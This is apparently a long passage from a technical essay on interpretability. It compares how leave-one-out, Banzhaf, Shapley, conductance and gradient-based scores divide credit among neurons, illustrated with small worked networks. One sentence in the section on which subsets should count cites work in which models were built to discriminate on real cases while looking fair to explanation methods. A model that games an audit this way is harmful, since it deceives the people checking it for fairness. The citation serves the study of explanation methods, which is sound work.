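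The leave-one-out effects are 1, 0 and 0, because either of neurons 2 and 3 can replace the other. The Banzhaf index, which comes from the study of voting power, averages what a neuron adds to each subset of the other neurons, weighting all subsets equally. Neuron 1 adds 1 to three of the four subsets of the other neurons, while neurons 2 and 3 each add 1 to one of four.

| Score | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
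|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

The same calculation produces all three rows, which differ only in how much of the rest of the network is assumed to be working. Each of the other neurons works independently with probability p. Neuron 1 adds 1 with probability 2p − p², the chance that at least one of the other two is working. Neuron 2 adds 1 with probability p(1 − p), the chance that neuron 1 is working and neuron 3 is not. Setting p = 1 gives the leave-one-out effects, and p = ½ gives the Banzhaf index. Averaging over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, a general result that Rozemberczki and colleagues credit to Owen (1972).

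None of these measures is a complete guide to removal. A researcher who deletes neurons 2 and 3 because each has a leave-one-out effect of zero reduces the metric from 1 to 0. The two neurons' Shapley values show that both matter, but they sum to only 1/3, which is less than the drop from removing the pair.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) discusses a case with this same structure, which goes back to the philosopher Peter Lipton. A species of beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. Lipton argued that people prefer to cite a necessary cause, here the temperature, over causes that are merely sufficient, such as either mutation. Kumar and colleagues conclude that dividing the outcome among all three conflicts with how people explain things. The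 leave-one-out scores of 1, 0 and 0 fit the preference Lipton described. But they don't show that a beetle with neither mutation has ordinary wings, so they are more useful for finding a single cause than for accounting for every part.

### How well the first three conditions hold up

The null condition is the least controversial, but it is weaker than it seems. It requires every null neuron to score zero, but other neurons can score zero too. A neuron can also have a nonzero score even when the intact network does not need it, as neurons 2 and 3 show. *Null importance* (2026) gives a similar example for input features, where a feature that the full model does not need still gets a positive Shapley value because it helps when another feature is missing.

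When v measures how well a set of features predicts the target, an irrelevant feature can also score above zero because it is correlated with a relevant one. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports a criticism by Verdinelli and Wasserman that a feature is null under such a v only if it is independent of the target and of every other feature. Ablation to a fixed baseline avoids this problem because a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero never changes v, however closely its activation follows another neuron's.

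Symmetry makes the scores depend on what we count as a player, even though it seems obviously right for two identical neurons. Suppose a network needs both neuron 1 and neuron 2, so each scores ½. If we add neuron 3 as a backup for neuron 2, we get the three-neuron example. Neuron 1's score rises from ½ to 2/3 although it works exactly as before, and the combined credit for the job neurons 2 and 3 share falls from ½ to 1/3. Kumar and colleagues show the same effect for a duplicated input. Scoring whole filters instead of their individual units may therefore change the scores in the rest of the network too.

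Kumar and colleagues discuss a remedy by Frye and colleagues (2019) that drops symmetry and averages only over orders that place causes before their effects. For correlated inputs, this can give all the credit to the original cause. But in an ablation game where neuron A feeds neuron B and the output needs both, B gets all the credit, because A is restored first and adds nothing while B is still ablated.

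Additivity has the weakest intuitive support, and the uniqueness proof relies on it heavily. Ghorbani and Zou defend it with the case of several hospitals that use one model but cannot share their test data. Each hospital can score the neurons on its own patients, and additivity lets someone combine the results. Kumar and colleagues reply that the sum of two games has little meaning, and they quote a textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein that calls the condition "not nearly so innocent as the other two". This objection is weaker for neurons, because the sum of two metrics often means something, such as the number of patients diagnosed correctly at two hospitals. But the proof also applies additivity to simple games that have a value of 1 only if a given set is present. Nobody uses these games as metrics, so someone who accepts additivity for the hospitals need not accept it for them.

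Without additivity, other rules also meet the remaining requirements. Kumar and colleagues describe one that gives null players zero and everyone else an equal share. It would give 1/3 to each neuron in the three-neuron example, and 2 each to A and B in the two-neuron network. They accept that this rule is useless for a linear model, where the Shapley value sensibly gives each input its coefficient times its distance from the average. But they object that the Shapley value does no better when a model multiplies its inputs. If the inputs are independent and average zero, each gets the same share regardless of the input's size.

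Suppose two neurons have activations of 10 and 0.1, which are multiplied to give an output of 1. With a baseline of zero, each neuron has a Shapley value of ½. Equal scores are reasonable for measuring the effect of removal, since ablating either neuron reduces the output to zero, but they are a poor guide to sensitivity, since the output's derivatives with respect to the two activations are 0.1 and 10, respectively. Kumar and colleagues judge Shapley values by whether they show which change would move the prediction most, which a share of the output is not meant to show.

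The Shapley value can also be derived without additivity. The economist H. Peyton Young proposed that a player's score should depend only on what that player adds to each group, a condition that Leino and colleagues call the marginality principle and adapt in a weaker form for their own measure. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only scoring rule that satisfies marginality, symmetry and completeness. The equal-shares rule violates marginality because A's score rises when B contributes more, even if A's contributions stay the same. Anyone who rejects the Shapley value because of additivity must therefore also explain what is wrong with marginality.

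### Must the scores sum to the total?

Leino and colleagues argue that measures of sensitivity need not satisfy completeness, and they also make an argument about attribution itself. Game theorists use two standard indices of voting power, the Shapley–Shubik index (the Shapley value applied to voting) and the Banzhaf index, and only the first satisfies completeness. Leino and colleagues cite the mathematician Philip Straffin, who showed that which index is better depends on how independent the players are.

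*Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) sets out Straffin's two results. Each voter says yes with some probability, and a voter's power is the chance that their vote decides the outcome. If each voter's probability is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, power equals the Banzhaf index. If all voters share one probability drawn the same way, power equals the Shapley–Shubik index. These results match the two calculations in the three-neuron example, because independent draws give each voter an average probability of ½, while a shared draw requires averaging over p.

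Straffin's indices measure the chance of being decisive, and such chances need not sum to 1, so a respectable measure of power can fail completeness. This shows only that not every useful score is a share. Someone who says that neuron 1 accounts for 75% of the metric, and neurons 2 and 3 for 25% each, has allocated 125% of it. Dividing each Banzhaf score by 5/4 gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which sum to 1, but the divisor changes from one metric to the next, so the rescaled scores are no longer additive.

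Ghorbani and Zou found that removing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random was enough to destroy its performance. The Banzhaf value measures what a filter adds when each of the others is kept with probability p = ½. Nearly every filter would add almost nothing at that level, so the Banzhaf scores would be close to zero throughout. The Shapley value averages over all p from 0 to 1, and its scores would come almost entirely from values of p above about 0.9. The Shapley value is therefore more informative for this network, though this has little to do with fairness.

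Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, go further than Leino and colleagues and argue that completeness can make a score misleading. They ask whether a user can tell from an input's score how the model would respond to a small change in that input. If the model has only one input, completeness fixes the score as the output at the actual input minus the output at the baseline. This difference does not depend on whether the output is rising or falling at the actual input, so the user cannot tell which from the score.

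The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It covers any method that satisfies completeness and, when the inputs do not interact, gives each input the score it would have on its own. Integrated Gradients and the usual Shapley-based scores both meet these conditions. For any two ways a model might behave near the actual input, there are two models, one behaving each way, with identical scores. If the class of models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, a user who infers this behaviour from the scores cannot be sure of doing better than a random guess. An example from Kumar and colleagues shows how the scores can mislead people. A model gives a person with x = 1 a result of 2 − (x − 1)² = 2, and the average result is 0, so x scores +2. The person might take this as advice to increase x, but any change to x makes the result worse.

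The theorem concerns the worst case, though Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on eight standard datasets. The theorem covers input features, but the one-input argument applies equally to a single neuron through which the whole output passes. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly, many times if necessary. These results don't count against completeness for someone who wants shares, but they do mean that a fair share should not be used to predict what happens when an activation changes slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues find the plain gradient more reliable for that.

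### Interactions disappear into the average

Ghorbani and Zou recommend the Shapley value partly because it accounts for interactions between neurons. In their example, a network performs better when two neurons are both present or both absent than when only one is present. They give no numbers, but a metric of 1 with both or neither and 0 with either alone would fit.

Adding either neuron first lowers the metric from 1 to 0, and adding the second raises it back to 1. Each neuron therefore contributes −1 in one order and +1 in the other, so both Shapley values are 0. Both leave-one-out effects are 1, and the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. The Shapley formula uses all four entries of the game, as Ghorbani and Zou say, but it gives these neurons the same scores as two neurons that have no effect.

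Nonzero scores can lose the same information. In a second network, neurons 1, 2 and 3 add 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 to the metric, with no interactions. Its Shapley values are identical to those in the three-neuron example, but removing neurons 2 and 3 together lowers the metric by 1/3 in this network and by 1 in the earlier one.

Interactions therefore need their own scores. For the two neurons in Ghorbani and Zou's illustration, the weights c(R) from the uniqueness proof are −1 for each neuron and 2 for the pair. These weights also sum to v(all) − v(none), which is 0, but the pair's weight shows the interaction. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) similarly scores both individual inputs and pairs of inputs to language models, using the Shapley–Taylor interaction index. But the number of scores grows quickly, with about 148 million pairs among the filters of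 Inception-v3.

### Which subsets should count

All four conditions take the game v as given, and much of the later criticism of Shapley values is about v. Kumar and colleagues point out that replacing some inputs while keeping others produces combinations that never occur in the data. If a model's third input is always the product of the first two, changing it alone creates an impossible example, and the model's output there reflects nothing it learned. They cite Slack and colleagues (2020), who exploited this weakness with models that discriminated illegally on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial cases used to compute the scores, so the explanations looked fair.

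Ablation creates similar combinations inside a network. Most subsets in the game give later layers activation patterns that no input produces and that the network was not trained to handle. The Shapley value needs the metric for all of these subsets, so it cannot meet Leino and colleagues' requirement that a score depend only on inputs that can occur. This objection is weaker for networks trained with dropout, which switches neurons off at random during training. Ghorbani and Zou trained a version of their face classifier with dropout, switching off half the filters on average. It was slightly less accurate, at 95%, and its scores were closer to zero, but removing the top 30 filters still ruined the classifier.

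A different objection to Shapley values comes from a series of papers on logic-based explanation, which call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that relevant features can score zero while irrelevant ones get nonzero scores. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

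A function of two binary inputs shows how an irrelevant input can get a nonzero score. Let the output be 1 unless the first input is 0 and the second is 1. Suppose both inputs are 1. The first input alone guarantees an output of 1 and the second alone does not, so the second is irrelevant. The standard method sets v(S) to the average output when the inputs in S keep their values and the others vary freely. This gives 3/4 with neither input fixed, 1 with the first fixed, 1/2 with the second fixed and 1 with both fixed. The Shapley values are 3/8 for the first input and −1/8 for the second.

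The negative score arises because fixing the second input lowers the average output while the first is unknown. That fact is irrelevant to someone who only wants to know what guarantees this prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) makes a similar point, that game theory allows every coalition, whereas an explanation should disregard some sets of features. Ablation to a fixed baseline does not solve the problem. If the two inputs are neurons with a baseline of 0, the metric is 1 with neither, 1 with the first alone, 0 with the second alone and 1 with both, so the scores are ½ and −½. Smoother models may not help either, since *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives further examples with real-valued outputs and cites an argument that the same faults can occur in differentiable models.

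*The Explanation Game* (2025), written by the critics themselves, concludes that the faults lie in the usual choice of v, not in the Shapley value, and proposes a logic-based replacement for v. In the two-input example, setting v(S) to 1 if the values in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise gives Shapley values of 1 and 0, as the critics would want. The four conditions hold for both choices of v, so they do not determine which one to use.

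## Where gradient scores depart from fair allocation

Gradient scores match the Shapley value when the metric is linear. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) proves that, for the inputs of a linear model with a baseline of zero, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion (the leave-one-out effect of an input) all equal the Shapley value. Removing an input changes the output by its coefficient times its value, whichever other inputs are present, and the derivative is the same everywhere.

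The same holds for neurons wherever the metric is a weighted sum of activations. Many classifiers compute the raw score for a class this way from their last hidden layer. If we drop the −1 from the two-neuron network, its output at x = 1 is 3 + 2 = 5, and gradient × activation, conductance, leave-one-out and the Shapley value all assign 3 to A and 2 to B. Internal influence assigns 1 to A and 2 to B because it leaves out the activations. With a baseline other than zero, conductance still equals the Shapley value as long as ablation resets each neuron to its activation on the baseline input. Gradient × activation does not, because it always measures activations from zero.

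### Null neurons and symmetry

In nonlinear networks, gradient scores satisfy only additivity, of the four conditions, without qualification. All of them are additive because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives.

Gradient scores satisfy a weak form of the null condition. If the metric doesn't depend on a neuron at any activation, its derivative with respect to that neuron is zero everywhere, and so is every gradient score. But the ablation game compares only two activations, the baseline and the actual one, and the metric can be equal at both while varying in between. Suppose a neuron has activation y = x and the output is |2y − 1|. At x = 1 the output is 1, and ablating the neuron to zero also gives 1, so the neuron is null. But the derivative at x = 1 is 2, so gradient × activation and internal influence at that input both give the neuron a score of 2.

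Conductance correctly gives this neuron zero, but it violates the same condition for neuron C in the earlier example of an activation that rises and then falls. Neuron C is inactive on both the baseline and the actual input, so ablating it never changes the value of the ablation game, yet its conductance is −0.5.

Symmetry fails in a similar way. Suppose two neurons, y₁ and y₂, both have activation x, and the output is y₁ · y₂². At x = 1 the output is 1, and ablating either neuron takes it to 0. The two are exchangeable in the ablation game, so each has a Shapley value of ½. The slope of the output is x² with respect to y₁ and 2x² with respect to y₂. Integrating these from x = 0 to x = 1 gives conductances of ⅓ and ⅔, the values Lundstrom and colleagues derive by applying Integrated Gradients to the same function of two inputs. Gradient × activation at x = 1 gives 1 and 2.

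One can defend the scores ⅓ and ⅔ because the output depends on y₁ itself but on the square of y₂. This makes no difference in the ablation game only because the game uses just the values 0 and 1, which equal their own squares. Sundararajan and colleagues define symmetry for the function instead of the game: if swapping two variables never changes the output, and the two have the same value and the same baseline, they must get the same score. Integrated Gradients meets that condition for inputs.

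Conductance can give different scores to two neurons that have equal activations and interchangeable roles in the output. Suppose y₁ = max(2x − 1, 0), y₂ = x, and the output is min(y₁, y₂). Both activations are 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 at x = 1, and swapping them wouldn't change the output. But y₁ is smaller between x = 0 and x = 1, so the output follows y₁ alone. Conductance is therefore 1 for y₁ and 0 for y₂, yet removing y₂ because of its zero score would take the output from 1 to 0, just as removing y₁ would.

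The result doesn't depend on the tie at x = 1. At x = 0.9 the activations are 0.8 and 0.9, the conductances are 0.8 and 0, and the Shapley values are 0.4 each. Gradient × activation also gives 0.8 and 0 there, because a small change in the larger activation doesn't change the output.

### Completeness holds one layer at a time

Of the conditions for fair allocation, conductance best satisfies completeness. But the scores in each hidden layer sum to the full change in the output, so the scores across a network with L hidden layers sum to L times that change.

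The smallest example is a chain in which neuron A has activation x, neuron B copies A, and the output copies B. At x = 1, A and B each have a conductance of 1 because each carries the whole signal, so their scores total 2 although the output has changed by only 1. In the ablation game, the output is 1 if both neurons work and 0 otherwise, so their Shapley values are ½ each. Their leave-one-out effects, like their conductances, are 1 each. When Dhamdhere and colleagues ranked the filters of nine GoogLeNet layers together, the scores summed to nine times the change in output.

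Dividing every conductance by the number of layers corrects the scores in the chain but doesn't solve the general problem. Suppose the first layer has 100 neurons, each with activation x, and the second has one neuron that computes their sum minus 99, or zero if that is negative. At x = 1 the second-layer neuron outputs 1, and ablating any of the 101 neurons reduces this to 0, so each has a Shapley value of 1/101. The conductances are 0.01 for each first-layer neuron and 1 for the second-layer neuron. Dividing them all by two still leaves the second-layer neuron's score 100 times as large as each of the others. It ranks first only because there are no other neurons in its layer to split the credit.

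Researchers have seen this effect when pruning networks. In *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) studied scores for individual weights, computed as the weight times the derivative with respect to it. They proved that in networks with ReLU-type activations these scores have the same total in every layer, counting the biases (the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums). The average score in a layer is therefore inversely proportional to the layer's size. Two established pruning methods based on related gradient scores pruned the largest layer of an untrained VGG-19-type network most heavily. With enough pruning, they removed all of that layer's weights, which made the network untrainable.

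The result applies to neurons too, because the scores of the weights and bias leading into a ReLU neuron add up to its gradient × activation. In a ReLU network without biases, gradient × activation is complete within each layer and equals conductance from a zero baseline. The two scores differ in the two-neuron network because the −1 acts as a bias. The 101-neuron example also needs a bias, and gradient × activation gives every neuron in it the same score, 1.

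Tanaka and colleagues use a score that is always positive, and they avoid emptying a layer by pruning a little at a time and recomputing the scores after each step. The layer's total stays fixed, so the scores of the remaining weights rise as the layer shrinks. Equal totals are less informative when scores have mixed signs, because large positive and negative scores in a wide layer can cancel.

Newer methods share parts of this pattern. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes two that researchers use on language models. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with a signal whose total is conserved between layers, so each layer's scores again sum to the same amount. EAP-IG averages the gradient along a straight line between two inputs and multiplies the average by the difference in activation. This resembles conductance, but the scores need not sum to the change in output. Suppose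 a neuron computes y = max(2x − 1, 0) and the output is max(2y − 1, 0). Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, all of it through that neuron. The output's slope with respect to y is 2 over the last quarter of the path and 0 before that, so EAP-IG gives the neuron ½, while conductance gives it 1.

The table compares the scores when no connection skips a layer and ablation resets neurons to their activations on the baseline input, which are zero for gradient × activation. The first row covers neurons that have no effect at any activation. The third covers two neurons that have the same activation and the same baseline, and that the later layers treat identically.

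| Condition | Gradient × activation | Internal influence | Conductance | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero if the metric ignores the neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zero if the neuron is null in the ablation game | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equal if later layers treat two neurons identically | Yes | Only at a single input | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equal if two neurons are exchangeable in the ablation game | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
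| Additivity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness within a layer | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Completeness across layers | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Ghorbani and Zou's criticism is therefore correct if "fair" means fair in the ablation game. But leave-one-out meets all three properties they name and fails only the requirement that scores add up to the total. Conductance, at least within a layer, meets that requirement but fails the three named properties.

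### Summed scores and the removal of groups

Completeness means that a layer's scores add up to the effect of ablating the whole layer, but it doesn't guarantee that the scores of some of its neurons add up to the effect of ablating just those neurons. Shrikumar and colleagues measured the difference in their digit-reading test, where they reset a tenth of a layer's neurons at once. The table gives the mean absolute errors for both layers they tested.

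| Method | First convolutional layer | Second convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 |
| Gradient × difference from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 |

Using ten times as many integration steps made no difference to conductance, so its error does not come from a coarse approximation of the integral. Completeness didn't help either, since gradient × difference is not complete and did just as well. Only the default version of DeepLIFT stands out. In the fully connected layers it uses the RevealCancel rule, which Ancona and colleagues describe as approximating Shapley values within each layer. DeepLIFT then combines these values across layers by the chain rule.

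This is some evidence that averaging over orders helps predict the effect of removing groups, but it comes from one small network. DeepLIFT also combines layers using a chain rule, which does not hold for Shapley values in general. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of multiplying three inputs, all equal to 1. If a network multiplies the first two and then multiplies the result by the third, the layer-by-layer scores are ¼, ¼ and ½. If it starts with the last two, the scores are ½, ¼ and ¼. The Shapley value for the whole function is ⅓ for each input.

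Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, ran a much larger test of the same kind. They set the weights of random groups of components to zero in three image classifiers and checked how well summed scores predicted the results. In one, a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters, they removed 5% of the filters at a time. Leave-one-out scores had a correlation of 0.34 with the outcomes, the highest of the existing methods they tried. Conductance and internal influence correlated poorly in all three classifiers.

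Their own method reached 0.65. For each image, it runs the network 100,000 times, each time with a different random group of filters removed, then fits one score per filter by linear regression. Each score estimates roughly what a filter adds when about 95% of the others are working, which corresponds to p = 0.95 in the earlier calculation. The method works best near the group size it was fitted to. In a smaller classifier, its correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when the share of filters removed rose from 10% to 15%.

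The comparison is somewhat unfair to conductance, which measures the change from a baseline input, not the effect of zeroing weights. The groups also spanned all the layers, so differences in layer width affect the sums. Still, there are better tools than conductance for predicting the effect of removing a group of filters. The Shapley value isn't designed for that purpose either, as the earlier example with two substitutes showed.

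### The Aumann–Shapley reply

Defenders of integrated scores can answer that Integrated Gradients is also a Shapley value, but of a different game. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that it matches a cost-sharing rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Each player in the ablation game is either in or out, whereas all the players in the Aumann–Shapley game enter gradually and in proportion, so that each has contributed half its final amount at the halfway point.

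Sundararajan and Najmi explain the link between Shapley values and Integrated Gradients by cutting each variable into m equal steps and treating every step as a separate player. The Shapley values of this larger game are calculated by adding the steps in random order. As m grows, a random order comes closer to raising all the variables together along a straight line. For a smooth function, the sum of the scores for each variable's steps therefore approaches that variable's Integrated Gradients score.

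The function y₁ · y₂² shows the transition. When a given step of y₁ is taken, the number k of y₂ steps already taken is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m. The share of y₁ is therefore the average of (k/m)², which is (2m + 1)/(6m). With one step, this is the ordinary Shapley value of ½. It falls to 5/12 with two steps and 0.35 with ten, and approaches ⅓ as m grows.

The two-neuron network provides a stronger argument for the gradual game. Its output is a + 2b − 1, and at x = 1 neuron A adds 3 to this sum and neuron B adds 2. Suppose another network does the same computation with five neurons that each add 1, three replacing A and two replacing B. The five are exchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 4/5. The three that replace A therefore get 2.4 in total, and the two that replace B get 1.6. These totals equal the conductances of A and B in the original network, where the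 Shapley values were 2.5 and 1.5. Splitting the neurons further does not change the totals. Unlike the Aumann–Shapley value here, the ordinary Shapley value thus depends on how the network divides the same computation among neurons.

Sundararajan and Najmi call the underlying property proportionality. If the output depends only on the sum of the variables and the baseline is zero, the scores should be proportional to the variables. For example, (y₁ + y₂)³ is 216 when y₁ = 5 and y₂ = 1. Integrated Gradients divides this into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. Proportionality is a natural requirement in a neural network because a neuron first sums its weighted inputs.

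The Shapley value has a competing property, which the same paper calls demand monotonicity. If the output never falls when a variable rises, raising that variable should never lower its score. Integrated Gradients violates this condition. For example, for min(y₁, y₂) with y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 3, y₁ is always the smaller on the straight line from zero, so it gets the full output of 1. If y₁ rises to 4, the output rises to 3, but y₂ is now always the smaller and gets all 3, so y₁'s score falls from 1 to 0. The Shapley values rise from ½ each to 1½ each.

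Sundararajan and Najmi also discuss the minimum, with values of 5 and 1, and find neither way of dividing the credit obviously better. They report Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but their own definition, which sets an absent variable to zero, gives ½ each. The reported values result from leaving an absent variable out of the minimum.

The straight-line score can also jump near a tie. When two activations change from 1 and 1.01 to 1.01 and 1, all the credit for their minimum moves from the first to the second, while their Shapley values stay at ½ each. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that such jumps can occur in networks with ReLU or max functions, and that changes in the score are bounded when the network's gradient itself changes smoothly.

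The earlier calculation with p leads to the Shapley value by keeping each neuron at full strength with probability p, whereas the straight-line path keeps every neuron at a fraction p of its strength. The two methods give the same scores if the output is linear in each activation while the others stay fixed. For example, both give each neuron half the credit for y₁ · y₂. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) also notes that the two scores coincide under certain conditions on the function, and that the Shapley value uses only the corners of the cube of possible inputs.

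The theory behind the Aumann–Shapley game assumes a very large number of players who each contribute a negligible amount. Ancona and colleagues find it unclear how well this assumption fits a model with few features, some of which matter a great deal. The same doubt applies to a classifier whose prediction changes when three or four filters are removed.

### Which uniqueness claims survive

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a theorem that would settle much of this by singling out Integrated Gradients as the only acceptable score. They claimed that path methods, which add up derivatives along a path from baseline to input, are the only methods that meet four conditions: completeness, linearity, a zero score for ignored variables, and dependence only on the function, not on how a network implements it. They also claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves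 symmetry without averaging over several paths.

Lundstrom and colleagues show that the first claim is false as stated. Its proof comes from work on cost sharing, which assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share. Neither assumption holds for neural networks in general. The counterexample is the product x₁ · x₂, which is 0 at both the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0). A path that raises x₂ to 1, then raises x₁ to 1 and finally lowers x₂ back to 0 gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of −1. This method meets all four conditions, but its negative score cannot come from any path on which each variable only moves toward its final value, or from an average of such paths.

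The condition that Lundstrom and colleagues add, described earlier, rules out such negative scores and makes the theorem hold. For networks with continuous derivatives, a method then satisfies the conditions if and only if it is an average over paths on which each variable only increases or only decreases. They extend the result to networks with ReLU and max functions, provided that almost none of the paths run along a crease in the function. A straight line to a tie in min(y₁, y₂) runs along such a crease.

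The repaired theorem still allows more than one method. The Shapley value, for example, is an average over paths that each switch the variables on one after another. Even among single-path methods, symmetry does not require the straight line. Lundstrom and colleagues cite Lerma and Lucas (2021), who construct other single-path methods that satisfy it. Sundararajan and Najmi show that Integrated Gradients is unique by adding proportionality and a rule about changes of units. Lundstrom and colleagues find the same gap in that proof and show that their extra requirement closes it too. The choice of method therefore depends on whether one wants proportionality, which leads to Integrated Gradients, or demand monotonicity, which leads to the Shapley value.

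None of this applies to conductance as a way to divide credit among neurons. The path through a hidden layer can double back, as it does for neuron C, so conductance can fall outside the class that the theorem describes. It is also an Aumann–Shapley value for the neurons only if their activations rise in proportion, as they do in the two-neuron network and in any ReLU network without biases when the path starts from a zero input. Otherwise, the Aumann–Shapley value for a layer would be the straight-line score that Dhamdhere and colleagues rejected. In their 2018 paper, they do not claim that conductance is unique, and justify it as the natural way to split Integrated Gradients by the chain rule.

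### Matching the game to the question

The ablation game suits questions about removal. If a researcher wants to know how much a classifier's accuracy depends on whether each filter is present, partial activations are irrelevant, and a score such as conductance can be zero for an essential filter. The Shapley value is also the only score in the table that supports statements about the whole network, such as "these 20 neurons, in six layers, account for 40% of the effect".

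Scaling all of a layer's activations by a common factor moves them along the straight line of the Aumann–Shapley game. Integrated Gradients, applied directly to that layer, divides the resulting change in output among the neurons.

Conductance measures how much of the change in the prediction passes through each neuron as an image brightens from black. Unlike the ablation game, it uses only activations that the network produces on some input, though a dimmed photograph may be unlike anything in the training data. Conductance also agrees with the input scores by construction, which is an advantage when tracing a prediction from pixels to neurons.

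Many users don't need to divide credit fairly among neurons because they only want to find neurons worth testing. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applies attribution patching to the MLP neurons in every layer of a model, and justifies the choice by the method's good results on a benchmark for locating the components behind a behaviour. Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing one neuron's activation, so its scores measure the same quantity in every layer and need not add up to a particular total.

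Gradient scores can rank connections well even when their sizes are not comparable. *FlyHack* (2026) compared integrated gradients and attribution patching with the measured effect of ablating each connection individually in a visual model built on a connectome (a map of the connections in a nervous system). The ablations used zero, an average value, or the value from a contrasting input as the replacement. The scores ranked the important connections highly under all three replacements, but their sizes were meaningful only for the replacement they were built for.

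## Interactions between neurons in different layers

Ghorbani and Zou's second criticism is that gradient scores capture only interactions between neurons in nearby layers. To test this claim, we need a way to measure interactions and a clear idea of what a derivative includes.

### Second differences and second derivatives

The interaction between two neurons is v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither). We discussed it earlier with all other neurons ablated, but we can also measure it with some or all of them working, as long as the same ones are working in all four terms. The interaction is a second difference, equal to what the first neuron adds when the second is working minus what it adds when the second is ablated. It is positive when two useful neurons depend on each other and negative when each can replace the other.

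Suppose two neurons in the same layer have activations of 2 and 3, and the metric is their product. The metric is 6 with both neurons present and 0 if either is removed, so the interaction is 6. The gradients are 3 and 2, so gradient × activation gives each neuron a score of 6, which is also its leave-one-out effect. Adding the two scores predicts a drop of 12 when both neurons are removed, but the actual drop is 6.

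The missing information is in the Hessian, the table of the metric's second derivatives. Each diagonal entry is the rate at which a neuron's slope changes as its own activation changes. Each off-diagonal entry, ∂²F/∂yᵢ∂yⱼ, is the rate at which one neuron's slope changes as another neuron's activation changes. If the activations in a layer change by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the metric changes by approximately

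Σᵢ δᵢ · ∂F/∂yᵢ + ½ · Σᵢ Σⱼ δᵢδⱼ · ∂²F/∂yᵢ∂yⱼ

Attribution patching uses only the first sum. For the product, the diagonal entries are 0 and the off-diagonal entries are 1. Ablating both neurons makes the first sum −12 and the second +6, which gives the correct change of −6.

For two neurons in one layer and a smooth metric, the interaction is the integral of the off-diagonal Hessian entry over all combinations of the two activations between their baseline and actual values. The entry at the actual input is the integrand's value at only one of those combinations. It gives the right answer for the product because the product's mixed second derivative is constant.

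### How far a derivative reaches

Because backpropagation works back from the metric through every layer, the derivative for a first-layer neuron in a 50-layer network includes the responses of neurons in all 49 later layers. It also depends on the activations of other neurons, and the chain rule doesn't limit this dependence to nearby layers. In the product example, the derivative for each neuron is the other neuron's activation.

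However, a derivative leaves out what happens far from the network's actual state. For example, consider a small network in which neuron A has activation a = x, a backup neuron B in a later layer has activation b = max(1 − 2a, 0), and the output is a + b. When x = 1, A's activation is 1, B's is 0 and the output is 1. Ablating A to zero raises B's activation to 1, so the output stays at 1. Ablating B alone changes nothing, because B is already inactive. Only ablating both reduces the output to 0, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

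| Score at x = 1 | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 1 | 0 |
| Conductance, baseline x = 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Leave-one-out, ablating to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, ablating to zero | ½ | ½ |

Gradient × activation gives A the full credit because a small change in A does not switch B on. Backpropagation does include B's response when B is active. At x = 0.25, where this is the case, the derivative with respect to a is 1 − 2 = −1, where the −2 is B's response.

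Conductance starts from x = 0, where A is inactive and both B's activation and the output are 1. As x rises, the output falls to ½ and then returns to 1. A's contributions over the two halves of the path cancel, while B scores −1 because its activation falls by 1.

In the table, conductance measures B from a baseline of 1, while the ablations measure it from 0. If ablation instead resets both neurons to their activations at x = 0, the leave-one-out effects of A and B become 0 and −1, the same as their conductances, and their Shapley values become ½ and −½. Matching the baselines therefore makes conductance and leave-one-out agree, but both still give A no credit, while the Shapley value gives it ½.

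With ablation to zero, the Shapley value differs from the other scores because of the state in which both neurons are missing and the output is 0. No non-negative input produces this state, since the output never falls below ½, so no path through such inputs can reach it. The Hessian at x = 1 doesn't detect it either, because the output bends only at a = ½ and all the second derivatives at x = 1 are zero.

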